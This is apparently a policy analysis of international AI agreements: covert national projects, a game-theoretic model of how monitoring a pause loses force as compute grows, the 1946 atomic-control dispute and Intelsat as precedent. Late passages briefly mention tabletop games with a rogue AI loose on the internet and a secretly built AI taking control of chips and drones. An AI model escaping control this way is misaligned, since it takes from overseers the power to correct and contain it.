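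In the scenario, a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents seems to need until about 2044 to build superintelligence, by which time the deal would have ended. It is this slow because about half of the world's compute is openly used for AI research, 200 times as much as the covert project has. One of the plan's contributors nevertheless puts the chance that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the others to act, at around 20%, but worries more about the deal breaking down for other reasons. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the modelling of covert projects a "current best guess".

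Plan A would also help a covert project more than the MIRI draft would, because its research transparency rule makes new algorithms available to everyone. One contributor estimates that such a project could use about 38% of the progress made under full transparency, compared with 7% if companies kept their algorithms as secret as possible. Plan A includes the rule despite this risk because openness makes safety rules easier to write and check. To compensate, the plan is designed to get most of its progress from extra compute, which is harder to steal than ideas.

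### What inspectors could see

The known methods of checking compliance work best on big projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how countries use AI chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two use separate devices that record data traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

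These methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speed assumed earlier, a thousand H100s running for two months would do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is already slightly above the MIRI draft's upper limit. As the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell, a project to develop it would become too small for these methods to cover.

The methods that rely on people don't need a large data centre. But Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and a smaller project could employ fewer people. They expect that states could get round hardware-based methods until engineers substantially improve them.

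According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, Plan A allows one or two years to develop this technology and assumes that untrackable compute will take about ten years to become feasible. If those ten years start with the deal in 2029, they end just before the plan's expected move to superintelligence in 2040, which leaves almost no margin for delay. A ban meant to last several decades would continue long after untrackable compute became feasible.

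### Why a pause gives less warning over time

Finding a covert project only helps if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that time changes during a pause. It shrinks even if both countries comply, because they keep installing chips.

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both continue safety research but stop making their AI more capable, so the gap between them stays the same. Their compute still doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development, it can advance by doing its own research, which goes faster with more compute, and by learning from the leader's methods, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month.

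At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader. The follower has less to learn as it gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months rather than six. A follower that waits a year before cheating has four times as much compute and catches up in 8.61 months. One that waits two years has 16 times as much and catches up in 5.74 months.

If the leader finds out in time, it can restart its own programme. Its response window, *w*, is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting.

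### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan gives each country a payoff for every outcome. Each gets 2.5 if both respect a pause and 1.0 if both race openly. A country that breaks the pause unanswered gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both race.

Monitoring changes this by making a secret advance risky. Suppose inspectors would discover one at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance that they discover it within the response window is then 1 − e^(−*mw*). If they do, the other country restarts, both countries race, and the cheat gets 1.0. Otherwise, the cheat gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

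2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*)

This means that the chance of getting away with it, e^(−*mw*), can be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Taking logarithms gives the condition for deterrence:

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*

Here ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and equals ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. If the response window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

But each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from a pause. A respected pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* for each country, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. At that limit, monitoring deters a race only while the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it after 18.9 months, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay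 for enough monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24, the pause is worth less than the 1.0 that each country would get from racing.

Deterrence in this sense is weak protection for a ban on something that could kill everyone. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout would have only a 32% chance of catching one in time. That is enough to deter a government that weighs its chances as the model assumes, but a government that tried anyway would probably succeed. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, they would have about a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. To cut a breakout's chance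 of success to 10%, they would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they would pay for.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions to see how long cooperation could last.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
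| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The 31.8-month figure is a limit of the example, not a date when cooperation fails. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and a secret advance started at month 31.8 or later would not have time to succeed before the planned restart.

Cheaper monitoring makes a large difference, and it may be achievable. Plan A's supporters expect the initial hardware to cost several billion dollars, with monitoring adding 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That would be small next to what companies spend on AI. But Gan's cost of 27 isn't in dollars, so it can't be compared with the supporters' estimate.

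Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. In this version, the follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matching cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32%. Gan therefore lowers the assumed risk when both countries comply from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of a respected pause from 2.5 to 2.6. That makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

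### When the rivals are evenly matched

Two countries of similar strength have less warning. At the start of the pause, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries will pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible.

If the countries are also equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. So Gan asks how large a lead the cheating country would need, and measures that lead in months of normal progress at full speed.

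| Lead that would be decisive | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never starts |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

Plan A might end up closer to this case than to Gan's main example. Its transparency rule spreads algorithms between the two countries, and both raise their capability ceilings together. By the 2035 pause, the American lead could be much smaller than at the start of the deal. That would make the deal fairer but give each side less time to react.

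Unequal stakes can also shorten cooperation. If the leader would win 55% of the control at stake in a race, instead of half, the follower gains less from a pause and has more reason to cheat, so cooperation lasts only until month 10.8.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the 18.9 months as a boundary for the chosen inputs, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. No evidence supports the particular values the model gives to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. The starting catch-up time of 12 months comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement.

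The results are also sensitive to how dangerous a race would be. The payoffs assume a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, as Gan simulates it, the risk is 80%. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then rather stay paused than race. The follower would know this, so monitoring wouldn't deter it from cheating. Safety research makes a race more survivable over time, and the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation then works only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where the risk from a race is 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause isn't valuable enough to justify much monitoring, and cooperation ends almost immediately.

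The argument also assumes that drawing level with the paused leader is enough to win, which Gan points out may be wrong. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months. The leader is still the first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because it does research much faster once it restarts. If getting there first is what counts, a follower's secret advance wouldn't be decisive, and the shrinking window would matter only if a temporary lead was useful in itself, perhaps militarily.

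In a version of Gan's model with slower AI progress, doubling the planned pause from 36 to 72 months keeps the last workable date at month 19.1. Plan A's pause is due to last five years, so it would need better terms than those in Gan's main example to survive, and a ban lasting decades would need much better ones. Gan's model leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier, and false alarms, which could make it harder.

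Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026 lists a finding that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which is slower than the fourfold growth Gan's model assumes. If we put the lower rate into Gan's formula for equal rivals and treat a 12-month lead as decisive, cooperation still lasts only until about month 17, instead of month 12.4.

The window shrinks in this way only if the secret programme's compute also grows. That is realistic if the government can secretly use some of the new chips it is legally installing. But if inspectors track every new chip and the programme has only a fixed stock, its catch-up time would stay roughly the same unless it found better algorithms. Tracking new chips well might therefore do more to preserve an agreement than finding the last few old ones.

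### Freezing compute as well

Gan's window shrinks as compute grows, so a ban that also froze the world's supply of compute should keep the window from shrinking. Gan doesn't model this case, but this result follows from the equations. In the main example, the follower would continue to need at least 12 months to catch up, more than the critical 6.89 months, and the countries could keep paying for the same amount of monitoring.

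The MIRI draft would let companies keep making chips, but would track new ones and limit how people use them. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version in which countries would decommission existing chips and the supply chain that makes them. They think a country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the looser version to keep the benefits of existing AI, relying on verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a variant of Plan A that would hold back capabilities mainly by limiting compute, which would be easier to enforce and would leave fewer chips for a race if the deal collapsed.

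Freezing compute would leave people with fewer chips for medical research and other legal uses, so the pressure to lift the ban would probably grow faster. A freeze also wouldn't lengthen a window that was already too short, such as the 4.4 months for a follower with as much compute as the leader. And a freeze alone wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, so the ban would still have to restrict research on them.

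## The 1946 dispute over banning atomic weapons or developing atomic energy jointly

Governments first argued over a choice between a ban and a joint project in 1946, when the subject was atomic energy. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and was the only country that could make them. That November, American, British and Canadian leaders declared that no country could keep a monopoly on such weapons and that there was no adequate military defence against them. The obvious remedy was to outlaw the bomb and have inspectors check that nobody was making one.

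The US government asked five consultants to study how to control atomic energy internationally. After seven weeks' work, they unanimously rejected relying on a ban on atomic weapons alone. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) instead proposed a joint project, an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. Historians usually call the report the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee above the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

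### Why inspectors would not be enough

A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. If countries ran such plants themselves and merely promised not to build weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each country meant to do with the output.

The consultants thought rivalry between countries would defeat inspections. Countries would go on competing for uranium and for industrial and military strength, and any country that suspected a rival of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme. Inspectors might even make the suspicion worse, since their job would be to question a nation's good faith every day. One large uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists and probably students, as well as materials.

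Barnard and colleagues also doubted that able people would take the job of enforcing a ban. They called the motive for doing so "pathetically inadequate", and thought the job would attract the sort of men who had enforced Prohibition. A body that also built reactors and did research could offer a career in a growing field, as the airlines did.

Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the science, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The American plants for separating uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, were enormous and used a lot of power, but the consultants pointed out that no law of nature required this. Gas centrifuges later did the same work with a small fraction of the electricity. For the same reason, the consultants thought the authority should study atomic explosives and be the only body allowed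 to do so.

The argument about recruitment is the weakest of these. It rests mostly on the comparison with Prohibition, and governments could presumably have offered better pay or let scientists serve for a year or two. The argument about knowledge is better, but it only shows that inspectors need a good laboratory, not that they need to own every uranium mine. The consultants argued separately for ownership.

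### Making the activity illegal whatever its purpose

If the authority alone could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be illegal, whatever the owner planned to do with the ore. Inspectors would only have to find the mine. The consultants compared this to a red light and thought it would make enforcement manageable.

The approach works only if making a bomb requires a few activities that countries can do without. The consultants said that anyone making a bomb had to get the raw materials, produce enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turn it into a weapon. They classed an activity as dangerous if it accomplished any one of these steps.

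| Only the authority could do this | Countries and companies could do this, mostly under licence |
|---|---|
| Mine and refine uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Use radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
| Enrich uranium | Run small research reactors |
| Run reactors and plants that produce plutonium | Run power reactors on specially diluted fuel |
| Study atomic explosives | Do most other research |

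The scheme depended on uranium, the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Rich deposits seemed to occur only in special geological conditions. Thorium could also yield explosive material, but only with a fairly substantial amount of uranium to start the process. The consultants hoped their rules would stay valid for a decade or two, and their judgement about uranium has lasted much longer. Even the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952, needs a fission explosion to set it off.

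The Acheson-Lilienthal Report predicted that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move as the science advanced, and proposed that an international authority redraw it. The authority would also have had a great deal of economic power. The dangerous plants that made fuel for safe reactors would have produced about as much power as the reactors themselves, so about half of all atomic power would have come from an international monopoly.

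### If a country seized a plant

The authority's plants had to be located in some country, and a few international guards couldn't stop that country's army. The consultants therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world. If a major power seized the plants on its own soil, the others would know at once and could take over the plants on theirs. According to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, that power would still need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. Plan A's choice of Canada and Mongolia for data centres applies a related idea to AI.

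The consultants hoped to lengthen this delay by "denaturing" the material. The authority would mix it with another isotope, or form, of the same element, so that it could still fuel a reactor but couldn't readily be used in a bomb. Isotopes of an element are chemically identical, so a country would need a separation plant to remove the added one, like the wartime American plants but smaller.

People soon expected too much of denaturing, and the US State Department corrected them within two weeks of publishing the report. In its press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, said that a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material, but only some months if the plant already existed. Some denatured material could still make a bomb, though a much weaker one.

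The idea has worked fairly well for uranium, since most power reactors now run on fuel with too little uranium-235 for a bomb. It has worked less well for plutonium. In 1977 the United States disclosed that it had successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

The American estimates of 1946 give a rough idea of how much warning other countries would have had.

| Route to a bomb | Estimated time |
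|---|---|
| A well-equipped country does everything itself | About 5 years |
| The same, with what the United States would disclose during the talks | Perhaps 4 years |
| A country diverts the fuel from one licensed power reactor | 2 to 3 years, for a few bombs |
| A country seizes an international plant | 12 months, or less with secret preparation |

Acheson's committee offered the five years as an example and doubted that any country besides Britain and Canada could manage it. But the Soviet Union, helped by spies in the American project, tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the report.

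Joint development would therefore have cut the warning time from several years to about one, at least for countries with a plant on their soil. But the warning would have been much clearer, and the other major powers would have had their own plants. Smaller countries without a plant would have had less warning and no way to build a bomb in response.

### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's convention

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American plan to the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the bomb was designed, Truman refused to give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union couldn't develop its own.

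Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, kept the international authority but added punishment. The consultants had relied mainly on warning other countries, which could then take whatever measures they liked. Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose their veto over those penalties, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

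Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Countries would ban the production, storage and use of atomic weapons, and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Like the AI bans discussed earlier, Gromyko's had no end date. It also had no inspectors, and each state would pass its own laws to punish violators. In June 1947 the Soviet Union added an international inspectorate to its proposal. Inspectors would visit plants periodically while countries went on running them, an arrangement the American consultants had rejected.

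### Who would have to go first

Gromyko's proposal to ban atomic weapons before setting up controls looked reckless to the Americans. They would have had to destroy their bombs within three months, while an effective control system would have taken years to set up. The United States was also demobilising its conventional forces quickly and regarded Soviet troops in Europe as a threat, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department. If the Soviet Union then built a bomb in secret, the Americans might have found out too late. They had good reason to worry, because a Soviet crash programme to build one continued throughout the talks.

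The American order of steps looked no safer to Moscow. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveyors and hand its uranium to an international body, while American factories went on making bombs with no fixed date for stopping. Gromyko complained about this at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), saying that the talks had already lost eight months and that some people wanted to use continued bomb production to put political pressure on other countries. At a later meeting, he said that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to a newspaper report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*.

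The consultants' report would hardly have reassured a Soviet reader. They required that the United States still be relatively secure if the plan collapsed, and they promised American readers that their country would be in a favourable position throughout the transition.

The Soviet concession would have been harder to reverse than the American one. Gromyko's draft banned weapons but not the plants that made their ingredients, so the Americans could have rebuilt their bombs faster than any other country could build its first. The Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its mines and factories secret again once foreign inspectors knew them. But Gromyko was asking the Americans to disarm in exchange for a promise they had no way to check, and it is hard to see any American government accepting that.

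The dispute over the veto probably mattered less, because punishing a great power would probably have meant war with or without it. Gromyko agreed that violators should be punished, but insisted on following the UN Charter, which let each permanent member of the Security Council block punishment. Gromyko said that abolishing the veto would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were the likely violators. That was a reasonable assumption, since few other countries could build a bomb.

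Barnard and colleagues left the order of steps to the negotiators. They thought the order might determine whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. This was a major omission, because the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the order.

### How the talks ended

At the end of December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union abstained, objecting that the plan didn't prohibit the bomb. According to OSTI, the plan was dead by early 1947, although the delegates kept talking into 1948. That year, the United States proposed suspending the commission's work, and speakers in the UN Security Council acknowledged that most of the commission's members agreed.

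The Soviet Union later offered to let the ban and the control system take effect at the same time. British and American delegates replied that this was an illusion, because countries could dispose of their bombs immediately but would need months or years to set up effective controls. Their objection was reasonable, though the two sides could in principle have matched each stage of disarmament to a stage of inspection.

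A better schedule might not have saved the talks. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they did not, the failure of the talks is weak evidence against joint projects, because Stalin might have rejected any plan that let foreigners into Soviet factories.

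A ban on atomic weapons would have been easiest to verify in the years when the American and Soviet governments were arguing about which step should come first. When the commission announced its deadlock, the American stockpile was so small that the government couldn't have hidden a significant number of bombs, according to a retrospective published by the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that now inspects nuclear plants. Nearly four decades later, the two countries had tens of thousands of warheads.

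### How much of the argument applies to AI

Neither plan took effect, so the dispute left some good arguments about how long each might have lasted but no evidence from practice. The 1968 nonproliferation treaty, which left atomic plants under national control subject to inspection, is a better test of what the consultants predicted.

Their main argument also addresses a weaker ban than the ones now proposed for AI. Gromyko's convention would have banned weapons but let countries keep running the plants that could make their ingredients. The MIRI draft bans the dangerous activity itself. A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal whatever its purpose, so finding one would be as clear a warning as finding an illegal uranium mine. A ban can therefore provide a clear warning without letting an international body do the forbidden work.

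The consultants spent much less time on a complete ban. Some people had suggested burying atomic energy and forbidding further research. Barnard and colleagues replied that attempts to suppress curiosity lead to "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars", which is close to Barnett's fear that a long AI ban would need a police state. But the consultants conceded that the case for complete prohibition might be very strong if atomic energy had no use except destruction. Their objection therefore depended partly on the benefits they expected, including electricity and treatments for cancer. The possible benefits of advanced AI are larger, so this part of their objection applies at least as strongly to an AI ban, although the MIRI draft would keep some of those benefits.

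Their point about inspectors' knowledge applies most directly to Plan A, where companies would keep improving their methods and inspectors would have to keep up, though the plan's transparency rule would help. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would mainly have to keep up with people working in secret, who would have fewer chips and colleagues. The inspectors would still need some experts who understood the forbidden methods well enough to recognise them, and whose own work wouldn't spread them.

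The hardest part of the 1946 plan to copy for AI is its reliance on controlling uranium. The consultants wrote that control would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. That is physically impossible, but nothing comparable fixes the number of chips that a dangerous AI needs. If better algorithms eventually made ordinary computers sufficient, inspectors would face a similar difficulty, and so would an international authority with the best laboratory in the world.

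## What a joint project gives its members to lose

A country that leaves a ban mainly loses the other members' restraint, while one that leaves a joint project also loses its share of whatever the project makes, which could include most of the world's advanced AI. Supporters of a joint project as a legal outlet for AI development think this extra loss would help it last longer than a ban. They also expect it to make cheating easier to detect, give researchers legal work, and stay ahead of covert projects.

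### The benefits of staying

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, expect the first benefits of their proposed project to be scientific, such as medical discoveries made with narrow AI. The project could give these to every member at almost no extra cost. If it later built general AI safely, its members would share the profits.

Plan A lets each country's companies earn their own profits, but a country that broke the deal could lose the chips it had installed since the deal began. The plan would put new data centres abroad and give each country a kill switch over the other's new chips, which would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the reasons to stay would get stronger every year, because economies would come to depend on AI and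 going back to the compute of 2029 would hurt them more. Under a ban, by contrast, the forbidden AI may get more attractive each year while members gain little new.

The most detailed terms are in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal from the research nonprofit Forethought. Members would get votes, the right to buy advanced chips, and profits in proportion to their investment. Non-members that agreed not to train frontier models would get a smaller share of the profits, cheap access to some of the project's AI, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused could not trade in AI or its products.

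Unless a country would lose these benefits by leaving, they don't discourage it from doing so. A country that left could keep using a cancer treatment the project had already shared, or an algorithm that companies had published under Plan A. It would lose future discoveries, access to other countries' models and perhaps its newer chips. A joint project would therefore have to keep producing things its members wanted.

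Kokotajlo's group has run about ten tabletop exercises in which the United States and China start out wanting a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, the players limited the compute used for AI development but couldn't see what developers did with it. A couple of years later, they had made little progress on alignment, and a new administration took office and lifted the limits. This fits the idea that a deal needs to show results, but a few games run by the group that wrote the plan are weak evidence.

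### Watching from inside and hiring the researchers

Plan A would have research data centres publish logs of their work in real time. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits from auditors, because a company could rush ahead between visits or pass off dangerous training as alignment research. A rival company reading the logs would have the expertise to recognise the deception and a reason to complain. Publishing the logs would address the 1946 consultants' worry about ignorant inspectors without requiring an international body to own anything.

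A single project would bring members' scientists together, but MAGIC's security rules would limit what they learned. Hausenloy and colleagues want the project to separate its scientists' work into compartments and vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. A government might therefore know less about MAGIC's work than about a foreign company's work under Plan A. In both cases, watching the approved work would make declared chips harder to misuse but would reveal much less about a secret site.

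A joint project would also give AI researchers legal work. Under the MIRI draft, many could no longer fully use their skills, and a covert project might tempt some of them. *Taking control* (2023), another paper proposing MAGIC, would have it hire researchers from around the world to work on controlling powerful AI. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's funding and exclusive equipment to attract the best researchers, whose contracts would forbid similar work elsewhere after they left.

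Giving AI scientists legal jobs would probably help only modestly to keep them out of covert projects. MAGIC would be one secure facility, or at most a network of fewer than ten laboratories, so it couldn't employ them all. Plan A would keep many more people in legal jobs because existing companies would continue operating. But a covert government project could recruit scientists through patriotism or pressure, and legal jobs elsewhere wouldn't do much to prevent that.

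### A frontier that keeps moving

If every country stops at the same level of capability, a covert project only has to pass that level to have the most capable AI, but if legal development continues, it has to catch up with AI that keeps improving. Kokotajlo says that Plan A's members could adjust their pace to stay ahead of any covert project they feared. They couldn't simply go as fast as possible, because the covert project would probably be copying many of their ideas.

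Suppose, as a simple example, that legal AI advances one unit a year and a covert project starts two units behind it. The covert project advances half a unit a year through its own work and also gains 38% of any progress legal developers make. The 38% is one contributor's estimate for algorithms under Plan A's transparency rule. Suppose also that superintelligence is six units beyond where legal AI starts. The table compares an immediate freeze with five years of legal progress followed by a pause.

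| Legal development | Covert project draws level | Covert project reaches superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | After 4 years | After 16 years |
| Continues for 5 years, then pauses | After about 10 years | After about 12 years |

In the second case, the covert project advances by 0.88 units a year at first, so the gap grows from 2 units to 2.6. It then takes just over five years to close. All the numbers except the 38% are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off: continuing legal development keeps the covert project in second place for longer, but the leaked progress helps it reach superintelligence sooner.

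The moving frontier is a good argument for an outlet if the main worry is that a rival will gain a military or economic lead. The argument is weaker if any secretly built superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI expects, because holding the lead wouldn't help unless the legal AI could find or stop the covert project. The moving frontier also gives less protection whenever the outlet pauses, as it does under Plan A for about five years from 2035.

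One of Plan A's authors compared it with a shutdown in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, after a reader suggested dismantling the chip supply chain instead. The author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI) might gain a large strategic advantage under a shutdown, while it wouldn't gain much under Plan A. The author imagined countries still negotiating in 2040 over how to restart AI development. By then, the covert project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The author had a model of such situations but still concluded: "I don't think it's obvious either way how it would go."

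Someone who replied in the same discussion put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70%, and suggested that most of the project's chips would fail after about five years, with no factories left to replace them. Plan A might be more vulnerable in one way, because it fills the world with chips, robots and drones, and somebody who secretly built a smarter AI could put it in charge of some of them. That would matter most during the pause, when a covert project has the best chance of overtaking the legal companies.

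The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises don't settle the question. In three or four of about 100 games, most of the world's data centres had shut down, the United States or China was running a small covert project, and a rogue AI was loose on the internet. The players ran out of time in each of these games before anyone could see who would win.

### How long Intelsat kept its members together

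Forethought's proposal is based on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. In exchange, they got the service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology.

Each country's votes depended on how much it used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, so the Americans couldn't make them without some European support.

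European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. They accepted American control on the condition that everyone would renegotiate later. Both sides correctly expected Europe to be in a stronger position by then. New agreements took effect in 1973, capping the American vote at 40% and creating a procedure for approving separate satellite systems.

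Intelsat lasted as an international organisation for 37 years, until its members privatised it in 2001. Its near-monopoly on international satellite communications lasted only a little over a decade, and its original voting terms lasted less than nine years. The Soviet Union set up a small rival system in 1971. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones such as Europe's EUTELSAT in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The United States also lost interest after the Cold War, since it had backed Intelsat partly to win over developing countries.

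A joint AI project's monopoly has to last, because a rival project could build the very thing the agreement was meant to prevent. Intelsat only lost some customers to a rival satellite system. Its monopoly lasted roughly as long as the eleven years Plan A requires, and much less time than a ban might have to last. Intelsat was also an easier case, because it was an agreement among allies and the Soviet Union stayed outside.

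Forethought's AI version would start with allies too. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%. China could join, but not as a founder. Major decisions would need support from two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Even if China bought all the shares on sale, it would have about 24% of the votes, too few to block a major decision by itself. To stop the United States from seizing the project, every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres and hold part of the encrypted model weights.

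The first treaty would again be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms by 2045, or within five years of building artificial general intelligence if that came sooner. Renegotiation worked for Intelsat, but five years of advanced AI could shift the balance of power much more than nine years of satellites did.

### When a share stops being enough

A member has reason to stay only while its share is worth more than what it could get by leaving. Governments also care how they compare with their rivals, which makes a suitable share harder to find.

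Suppose a US-Chinese project is worth 100 in total. Without it, the United States would get 50 and China 20, and the other 30 would be lost to racing and accidents. If each country cared only about its own gain, any American share between 50 and 80 would leave both better off.

Now suppose each government subtracts half of its rival's gain from its own. If the American share is *x*, the project is worth *x* − 0.5(100 − *x*), or 1.5*x* − 50, to Washington. Having no deal is worth 50 − 10 = 40, so Washington needs a share of at least 60. The same calculation for Beijing gives an American share of at most 70. A split of 65 to 35 satisfies both.

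| Situation | American shares both would accept | Would 65 to 35 hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each country cares only about its own gain | 50 to 80 | Yes |
| Each subtracts half of its rival's gain | 60 to 70 | Yes |
| The same, but China could now get 30 without a deal | 57 to 63 | No, China would leave |
| The same, but the United States could now get 60 without a deal | 67 to 73 | No, the United States would leave |

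China would reject the 65 to 35 split once it could get more than 27.5 without a deal. If its prospects outside the project grew by 10% a year and everything else stayed the same, it would reach that point in a little over three years. If the project grew more valuable, as Kokotajlo expects, China would have more reason to stay. A member's incentive to stay depends on whether its outside prospects grow faster than the value of its share.

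If governments disliked a rival's gain as much as they valued their own, the range of acceptable splits would shrink to just one, 65 to 35, and the slightest change would upset it. Avoiding a shared catastrophe wouldn't widen the range, because it would benefit both sides equally. Real governments presumably also care about their own survival and prosperity, however their rivals fare, so there is probably some room to bargain.

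In the last two rows of the table, there are still splits that both countries prefer to no deal. The countries could renegotiate, as Intelsat's members did, if they had an accepted way to do it and did so before either walked out.

### Plan A's unsettled bargain

Critics say that Plan A lacks such a process and that its terms will be hard to sell to both countries at once. On the second point, Friedman argues in a newsletter essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that China would like the plan because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but that those terms are the most likely to make Washington refuse. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Friedman adds that inspectors can tell a country whether its rival is complying but can't give it a reason to stay in the deal as the balance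 of power changes. Chinese leaders might also fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled.

The plan's supporters describe it differently depending on which country they are discussing. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander says that an "enforced tie" would suit China because it is losing the race. Kokotajlo says that the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout. Both could be true if the two countries had equally capable models and the United States ran more copies. But more copies would mean more AI workers, and Chinese officials might not consider that a tie. Alexander acknowledges that unequal growth could start a new arms race. If two economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year, the faster one would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A would address this by confining the fastest growth to special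 zones that every country can monitor.

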